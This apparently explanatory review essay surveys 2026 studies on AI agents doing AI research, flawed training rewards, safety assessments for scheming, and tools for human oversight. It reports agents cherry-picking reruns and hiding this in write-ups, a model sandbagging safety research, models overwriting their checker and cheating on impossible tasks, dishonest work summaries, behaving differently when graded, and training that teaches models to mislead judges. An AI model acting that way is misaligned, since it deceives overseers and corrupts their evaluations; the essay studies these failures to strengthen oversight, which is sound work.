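A research report contains both results that a specialist can check and judgments that may stay open for years. Suppose a team develops a training method meant to make a model more honest. Anyone can run the code and confirm that the share of false answers on a test fell from 30 to 20 percent. Explaining the drop is much harder, because the model may have become more honest or may just answer "I don't know" more often. A reviewer has to think of such alternatives and decide whether the team's experiments rule them out. The drop also doesn't show whether the experiment was worth running.

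Scientists leave these judgments to peer review, which is noisy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two occasions on which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, which means that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. For example, if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and half of their choices overlap, they disagree on 25 papers.

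Three studies from 2026 tested AI agents on research into AI. The studies differed in how much they left to the agents' judgment, and their results varied widely.

### Choosing experiments when there is a score

AI researchers use the term *research taste* for the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured experiment design and interpretation. They wrote eight tasks on subjects such as selecting training data, each with a numerical score to improve. The model described its experiments in words, and a separate agent wrote and ran the code, so coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard.

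The main result is a *compute multiplier*. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost \$282 on average, compared with \$9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so the recent gains seem to come mostly from reaching good results sooner.

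Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to verify, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. Real research seldom gives answers that quickly. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the 0.54 figure understates the model's ability because the experts it was compared with had still seen their scores.

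The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

An AI labeler checked 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. It also found none in the experts' submissions, most of which combined known techniques. A model could therefore match the experts on these tasks without inventing anything.

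### Inventing a method

The research group Epoch AI directly tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

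On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from steps the rules didn't allow. Correcting for both left 15 percent, which Sol seems to have got by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups made the research look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so picking the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. If identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average beat a typical run by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own. Both write-ups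 also gave long explanations of mechanisms that had very little effect.

Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. Epoch's researchers could see what had happened because they had the transcripts of the models' reasoning, but someone with only the write-up would have had to repeat the experiments to find out.

SDPO is a hard standard to meet, since it is a published success, and many human researchers with the same budget would presumably have failed too. But newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still fell short of its results, so inventing the method wasn't the only obstacle.

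### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model has seen before. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 worth of model use and additional computing for experiments. Those researchers then graded Claude's paper as they would a conference submission.

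The agents completed the engineering. They debugged rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and produced full manuscripts, although the researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

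The agents did worst at deciding what their experiments had shown. The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ideas after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewing authors, called this inference "a huge leap".

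AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A separate reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, both papers deserved rejection, so the results don't show whether the agents' reviewer would have accepted a good one. A reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record, so this isn't enough evidence that AI can already judge research better than it can do research.

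The human reviewers weren't neutral, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had answered the same questions themselves. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that 6,749 scientists who rated AI ideas based on their own papers favored those that resembled their own ideas. That bias probably didn't decide the outcome here, because the agents' first ideas resembled the reviewers' own. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to disqualify them.

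### Why the results differ

Differences between the models used explain little of the difference in the studies' results. Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78. So the model that wrote poor papers without a score to improve was roughly as efficient as the best experts when it had one.

In TasteVal, someone had already chosen the problem and decided what would count as progress. A bad idea used up one experiment, and the score soon showed that it was bad. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent had to work out whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small. It often got this wrong, and the mistake affected everything it did afterwards. Epoch's agents also had a score, but they needed a new idea to raise it substantially.

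The human standards also differed. TasteVal compared models with experts who had the same computing budget, while the two NeurIPS papers took months of work. People with only six days might also have written weak papers, so the two rejections don't show that the agents were worse than people working under the same limits.

The score may also have affected how honestly models reported their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent results. When they reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes as Opus 4.8, but it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. The same model left its reruns out of its write-up for Epoch. A plausible reason for the difference is that Epoch's task gave it a number to inflate, but one run of each kind can't establish that.

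All these models date from 2026, and newer ones will do better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). But judgment outside a benchmark was still a problem in November. Hong tested six models that month on tasks from Epoch's own work and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

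None of the three studies tested whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. The evidence on that is weaker because the right answer is usually whatever people prefer. Anthropic built the TASTE benchmark from pairs of proposals for AI safety research, focusing on cases where experienced researchers agreed on which was better. Human experts picked the preferred proposal about 77 percent of the time, and Fable 5 picked it 60 percent. With 92 comparisons, 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing.

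*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The agents were better at finding the general directions researchers took than the concrete approaches. But this method counts a good idea that nobody pursued as a failure, so it partly measures how conventional a model is.

### Deciding that a model is safe

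Mistaken conclusions are especially dangerous when a developer relies on them to release a more powerful model. Under some AI safety plans, agents would do much of the research on whether their successors are safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that this could produce false confidence even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Agents may also try to deceive people, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it.

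In the plan they consider, the research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor.

Such an assessment depends on judgments that are hard to supervise. Someone has to decide how much stand-ins such as honesty tests reveal about a model's behavior when the stakes are real, and how to combine many of these results into one probability when their errors may be correlated.

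Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find than human errors, partly because the mistakes will be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Copies of one model also share blind spots, and they can produce far more research than people have time to read.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

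Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem of correlated errors with ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If the papers all rely on the same theory of how models behave, the risk is much higher than it looks.

Some made-up numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose researchers start out thinking that a model is as likely to be scheming as not. They run ten studies, and none finds any sign of scheming. Each study always clears a harmless model, but it also clears a scheming one half of the time. If $m$ is the chance that all ten would clear a scheming model, the remaining probability that this model is scheming is

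$$\frac{m}{1+m}.$$

With independent errors, $m=(\tfrac12)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, so the remaining risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume a scheming model can't recognize a test, and that there is a 10 percent chance this is wrong. If it is wrong, the model behaves well in every study and all ten clear it. If it is right, each study independently clears a scheming model with probability $\tfrac49$. Any one study is then exactly as reliable as before, since $0.1+0.9\times\tfrac49=\tfrac12$. But for all ten together,

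$$m=0.1+0.9\times\left(\tfrac49\right)^{10}\approx 0.1003,$$

and the remaining risk is 9.1 percent, about 90 times higher.

| Studies that find nothing | Risk if errors are independent | Risk if studies share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 11% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

The results don't show which column applies, because every study finds no scheming in both columns. Another 90 studies of the same kind would barely reduce the risk. One more study that didn't depend on the assumption would cut it to 4.8 percent, even if that study also missed scheming half the time. Developers should therefore look for shared assumptions and test them directly, but they can do this only for assumptions they have noticed.

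### Can science correct the errors in time?

Human research has the same faults, including errors shared by a whole field, such as the belief in the aether. Physicists abandoned that belief because they kept running experiments and building on one another's ideas until the wrong ones failed. AI agents could speed up this process because they can easily repeat experiments and leave a detailed record of their work, which few human scientists provide. Epoch's researchers used such a record to find the misleading reruns.

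Bowkis and colleagues agree that iteration has often corrected errors in science, although it works better in physics than in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. But they argue that safety research may get its feedback too late. If an assessment is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error, which could be catastrophic.

This reply is convincing for a model that could do irreversible harm the first time it misbehaves, but less so for the weaker models that come before it, because developers can study those models' failures and improve the next assessment. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models tend to write down what they intend to do. The disagreement is about how much those lessons will apply to models that are better researchers than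 people. Gradual change would leave time to correct mistakes, but if a model gained a new ability, such as recognizing when it is being tested, many earlier studies could become invalid at once.

They consider training agents on tasks that are easier to check, in the hope that the skill carries over, and breaking hard judgments into smaller ones. They don't think either remedy is ready.

Their claim that agents' errors are harder to find than people's also needs testing. The studies by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues can't settle it, because they report only the errors that someone found. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would search for them with AI assistance. The first team would know how many errors were hidden, so the researchers could count how many the second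 team missed.

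## What training does when human judges are wrong

A human judge who approves a wrong answer misleads anyone who relies on it. If a developer trains a model on that judge's verdicts, the approval also rewards the wrong answer, and the model will produce more answers like it. The harm depends less on how often judges err than on whether their errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Random and systematic error

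A judge's error is *random* if it depends only on whether the answer is right, such as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. It is *systematic* if it depends on some other feature of the question or the answer, such as a confident tone.

Random errors mostly cancel out. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short Python programs and sometimes inverted all the verdicts on a group of attempts at the same problem. Inverting each group with probability $p$ reduced the average training signal to $1-2p$ of its normal strength, so inverting 20 percent of the groups left 60 percent of the signal. They drew new random errors each time the model saw a problem, so no particular kind of wrong answer was reliably rewarded.

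With correct verdicts, the model's average score on new problems rose from 49 to 89 percent. Inverting the verdicts in up to 20 percent of the groups lowered the score by less than one point, and inverting 30 percent lowered it by about two, though the real losses could be a few points larger. Scores dropped sharply when 40 percent or more were inverted. Human raters are more likely to misjudge single answers than to invert a whole group, and errors on single answers seem to do more harm. When only 10 percent of the individual verdicts were wrong, the score fell by about four points, in one or two runs per setting.

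Systematic errors have more varied effects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built faults into a checker for sums of decimal numbers. With a correct checker, their models' accuracy rose from about 20 percent to about 90 percent. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. Another padded its answers with repetitive English words, which caused the language-detection software to misidentify the language. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than they would have otherwise.

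Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, the models learned to get close. By about step 50, nearly every attempt earned the reward, which left little reward to gain by improving. Results were even worse when the checker accepted close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

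The same study included the checker that rewarded the word "python" and ruined the model trained on it. The damage came from the model learning to write some code and then invent its output, not from the word itself. When asked for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, the model answered −33.054 instead of 79.637. A checker that rewarded the word "Certainly" did less damage, because a model can open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly.

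### A worked example

Human judges probably make both kinds of error. Suppose they accept 90 percent of right answers, 30 percent of plainly wrong ones and 95 percent of persuasive wrong ones. Before training, 60 percent of the model's answers are right, 35 percent are plainly wrong and 5 percent are persuasively wrong. A simple way to represent training is to multiply each share $s_i$ by a factor that grows with its acceptance rate $a_i$, then rescale so that the shares add up to one:

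$$s_i' = \frac{s_i\,e^{k a_i}}{\sum_j s_j\,e^{k a_j}}.$$

The number $k$ is how hard training pushes towards acceptance. If training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and $k$ is one divided by the penalty's weight, this formula gives the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty. Without a penalty, raising $k$ is roughly like training for longer. Rad and colleagues similarly describe training as natural selection among ways of reasoning.

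| $k$ | Right | Plainly wrong | Persuasively wrong | Judges accept | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 69% | 38% |
| 7 | 89% | 1% | 10% | 90% | 91% |
| 20 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 91% | 95% |
| 60 | 37% | 0% | 63% | 93% | 95% |

Training improves accuracy at first. Judges accept right answers three times as often as plainly wrong ones, so the plainly wrong ones almost disappear. The remaining answers are then mostly right ones and persuasive wrong ones, and judges slightly prefer the persuasive wrong ones. Accuracy peaks at about 89 percent near $k=7$, drops back to 60 percent by $k=42$ and keeps falling.

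A developer who tracks only approval would not notice accuracy falling, because approval rises throughout. The judges' standards stay the same, but they accept a growing share of wrong answers because the ones that survive training are the ones they can't detect. Accuracy starts to fall exactly when that share exceeds 90 percent, the rate at which they accept right answers.

Testing the judges before training would not have revealed the problem. Judges who accepted a random 38 percent of all wrong answers would have scored the same on that test, but training on their verdicts would have brought accuracy above 99.9 percent by $k=20$.

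This simplified example assumes that the model can't learn to solve new problems or find new ways to persuade, that the judges never notice they are being fooled, and that every question is equally hard. The result also depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If judges accepted 96 percent of right answers rather than 90, accuracy at $k=60$ would rise from 37 percent to 96. Accuracy would instead be 97 percent if only one answer in a thousand had initially been persuasively wrong.

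### The first experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, was the first direct test of whether this happens when real people judge. They trained two small models and had people evaluate the models' answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, typically several thousand words, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. Readers without a time limit had established the right answers for the reading task, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether a program was correct.

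For the reading task, the rewards came from two models trained to imitate human judgments. One was trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. There weren't enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, much as their evaluators had checked code in a pilot study.

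| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three. With rewards based on similar arguments, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

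Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But those programs were more tangled, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. In the reading task, the untrained model sometimes argued for both answers at once, while the trained model argued consistently for one and invented more convincing evidence.

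When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and false acceptance increased much less. This suggests the flawed reward, rather than training in general, made the wrong answers so convincing.

### Problems with the experiment

The reading task had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages to a small fraction of their length before showing them to the model in training. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. Because it had almost no way to earn rewards by answering correctly,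 it could only improve by becoming more persuasive.

They then repeated one of the two reading setups, this time using the full passages and a newer model that could reason before answering. Training on general preferences now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. But they had no human evaluators, so they didn't test whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

The original researchers reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many developers shorten texts in training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check long sources. That choice is fair, since people often do judge an argument without reading the source. Hiding most of the passage from the model being trained is harder to defend, because a developer would normally want the model to have a chance of answering correctly.

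The programming result seems more reliable. The experiment's code truncated about 30 percent of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that and similar faults explained most of the effect, though they didn't rerun the experiment. The experiment's best evidence is therefore that a model trained to pass two easy tests fooled programmers, which is as much evidence about incomplete tests as about human feedback.

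*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent. On the study's Marketplace benchmark, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are technically true but misleading.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a more extreme setup that rewarded a model only for changing a listener's beliefs. On one set of test cases with a stubborn listener, the model's fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. Fabrication was less common in training with a neutral listener, so a judge who is merely harder to convince may not help. But truth never affected the reward in this experiment, whereas ordinary raters try to reward it.

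### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the ratings probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

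The users may have been right about which answers they liked, but it was a mistake to treat that as evidence that the answers were good for them. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The checks before release had much the same weakness as the reward. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, and automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

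Users noticed the problem within days because millions of people were using the model and flattery is fairly easy to spot. They would probably take much longer to notice that a model had become better at defending wrong answers to technical questions.

### Gaming the tests

Rewards computed by a program can be just as misleading as human judgments if the program checks too little. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which models had to find a general rule behind some examples, but the checker tested only whether each example had the right label. On up to 74 percent of the hard problems, one trained model listed the labels instead of stating a rule.

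The results are worse if the model can change the checker. In another experiment, a small model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. Its first attempts to do so failed, and it went back to solving problems honestly for a while, so an inspection then would have been reassuring. It later succeeded, and by the end it cheated 99.9 percent of the time and solved 1.2 percent of the problems.

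Incomplete tests don't always do this much harm. Faulty tests in a popular set of Python problems inflated one model's training score by about eight points, but its accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The model didn't find a general way to exploit the gaps in the tests, and the number of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 training steps.

Developers now measure cheating in finished models and publish the results in *system cards*, the reports released with new models. Anthropic gives its models coding problems that cannot be solved honestly, so the right response is to admit failure. The rates below come from *Reward Hacking*, which summarizes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, and from the technology site All Things How, which reports those for Claude Opus 4.7.

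| Model | Cheats by default | Cheats when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Every rate is a multiple of 2.5 percent, so the test may have had as few as 40 attempts. If the test was that small, the difference between 45 and 37.5 percent could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.7's better response to instructions is more likely to be real.

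A model can also leave the tests alone but misreport what it has done. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a marketing company's guide to the system card, reports that 65.2 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 4.6 percent of Fable 5's. Even allowing for the source, this large improvement suggests that developers can train much of the behavior away. The guide also reports that Fable 5 behaves differently when it detects that someone is grading it, so its rate in ordinary use could be higher.

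Other evidence is less encouraging. METR couldn't get a usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, compared models' coding scores under a standard setup and a stricter one, because the standard scores partly reflected access to known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91 percent under the standard setup to 82 percent under the stricter one. Cursor found this kind of cheating far more common in newer models than in older ones, although GPT models didn't show the same trend. Cursor's own model had the largest drop on one benchmark, a result the company had no reason to invent.

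These tests measured finished models, so they don't prove that flawed rewards taught the models to cheat. But when training rewards passing tests, a model gets full reward for a trick that passes them and none for admitting that a problem is impossible.

### When more training widens the gap

More training raises accuracy as long as judges accept right answers more often than they accept the wrong answers the model is currently producing. Training changes which wrong answers are left, so Gupta and Joshi want researchers to measure a checker's errors on the model's own output at both the start and the end of training, and to track true performance alongside the reward.

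The quality of the judge makes a large difference. In one study, training with AI judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. In another, AI judges graded medical answers against lists of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. There was no such rise with a strong judge.

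Whether a blind spot does harm also depends on how often the model's answers trigger it. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with many short phrases in place of "python". Phrases that were initially common and tended to accompany wrong answers ruined the model. Rare phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers mostly disappeared, because correct answers earned rewards more reliably. A flaw that is harmless with one model may therefore become a problem with a more capable model that triggers it more often.

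Difficult tasks are the most dangerous, because the model starts with few right answers for training to reinforce. Suppose the model in the worked example starts with 5 percent of its answers right, 90 percent plainly wrong and 5 percent persuasively wrong. With the same judges, accuracy peaks at 38 percent, and by then the judges accept 90 percent of its answers. Further training lowers accuracy even as approval keeps rising. Developers face this situation when they use human feedback to train a model on tasks that it can't yet do and that people can't check.

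Egashira and colleagues found that alternating their faulty checkers with a correct one can help. Using the correct checker on every tenth step was enough to get stalled models improving again, but the model that learned to fake its code's output needed it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the habit the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

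## Tools that help people check

People who can't check an answer alone can get help from another model, or from the model that wrote it. If this help improves as fast as the models do, people's ability to check answers can keep up with what the models can do. A model can criticize an answer, break it into smaller parts, debate it in front of a judge, or replace the human judge.

### Questioning the model

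The simplest kind of help is a conversation. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a chat assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant did alone. This suggested that people can catch a model's mistakes by questioning it, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation.

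On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. They did best when they sent none. This fits a simple strategy: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept the model's. If a person knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions, and the model is right on a share $a$ of those, the strategy beats the model alone by

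$$k(1-a).$$

The other questions make no difference because the person just repeats the model's answers to them. Someone who knows 30 percent of the answers gains 10.5 points over a model that gets 65 percent of those questions right, but only 1.5 points over one that gets 95 percent right. The person can get this gain without recognizing any bad arguments. It comes from things the person knows and the model doesn't, so it shrinks toward zero as models learn more.

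The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so long conversations would more often end in wrong answers even if cross-examination helped. The strategy also can't explain the gains on the story questions, since nobody knew those answers in advance.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban, subjects where participants were unlikely to have knowledge the model lacked. Every question had two possible answers. In the first experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time and people who consulted it 69 percent, so they would have done better to accept its answers. A second group also read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73 percent, not clearly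 different from the model's own score.

The study's extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), looks at 72 conversations in which people got the right answer even though the model had been wrong when first asked. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, people noticed contradictions in what the model said, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions will work less well on stronger models, which tend to be consistent even when they are wrong.

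### Twenty minutes of research per question

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

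The people with the list got 73 percent of the questions right, compared with 74 percent for the people without it and 75 percent for GPT-4. At 20 minutes per question, the participants did about 1,700 hours of research and scored no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer after researching it. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. Many participants took a failure to find contrary evidence as a sign that GPT-4 was right. One participant who couldn't follow a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

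Part of the problem may have been that the topics were too difficult. Experts thought only 39 percent of GPT-4's suggested research questions were likely to help a non-expert. GPT-4 was also wrong on just 12 questions, so misleading search results on a few of them could have affected the average. Participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't completely credulous.

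The extended version adds a comparison group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more. Two got 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two got only 50 and 58 percent. Seeing GPT-4's answer seems to have moved nearly everyone's score towards GPT-4's own, which helped the weakest researchers and held back the best. The evidence is weak because the group was small and not randomly assigned, but it would be worth testing whether good reviewers do better when they research a question before seeing the model's answer.

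The study used old models and non-experts, and Recchia and colleagues say it reveals little about scalable oversight in general. Its most useful contribution may be a harder standard for other methods, that people who use a method should do better than people who only hear the model's preferred answer. When they wrote, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges of a leading model had met this standard.

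### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Researchers hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, so a judge who couldn't solve the problem can still follow the argument.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. According to the extended version's summary of their results, judges were more likely to agree with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate, and debate did better. But the consultants were arguing for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusted them would have been right only half the time. In practice a model argues for its own answer, so a judge who trusts a model that is right 90 percent of the time will be equally accurate.

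Debate has worked less well when the model chooses its own side. With weak AI judges, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no consistent overall advantage for debate. It made judges more accurate when the model was wrong but less accurate when the model was right. The more often the model is right, the worse this trade is for overall accuracy. If the model is right 75 percent of the time, a one-point loss in the judges' accuracy on its right answers cancels a three-point gain on its wrong ones. If it is right 95 percent of the time, the same loss cancels a 19-point gain. A developer may still want that trade when accepting a wrong answer would be especially harmful, so experiments on debate should report separately how often judges accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

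A later experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They were 4 to 10 percent more accurate with debate than with consultancy. On the COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream beliefs improved by up to 15.2 percent, while skeptical judges improved by 4.7 percent. Debate may therefore have worked partly by strengthening correct beliefs that people already held, which wouldn't help on a question nobody can answer yet.

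Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how debate changes as models improve. More capable judges won more often, and more capable debaters didn't make the judges do worse. That would be very good news for people's ability to check AI models, but the questions didn't get harder. According to the extended version, the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

### Critiques that name an error

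A critique gives the reviewer a specific error to check. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone. They could spend less time searching the code and more time deciding whether a reported bug was real.

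*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that uses AI for both of these jobs. One part searches a proof for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces. Another examines each reported error several times and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects a proof if it finds one serious error. The second job does seem easier. A model had a 68 percent chance of telling a bad proof from a good one when it judged whole proofs, and a 90 percent chance of telling a serious error from a harmless one when it judged specific reported errors.

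Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on research-level proofs from First Proof. They allowed it to reject at most 5 percent of the correct proofs and measured how many wrong ones it filtered out. It caught 58 percent, compared with 36 percent for counting votes across 16 verdicts from the same model. If one proof in ten were correct, an expert would have to read about ten proofs to find a correct one with no filter, seven with voting and five with OSVerify.

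So the experts find about twice as many correct proofs in the same time, but four of every five proofs they read are still wrong. The real benefit may be a little smaller, because the researchers chose the rejection cutoff using the same proofs they tested it on. On the other hand, they used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the checker.

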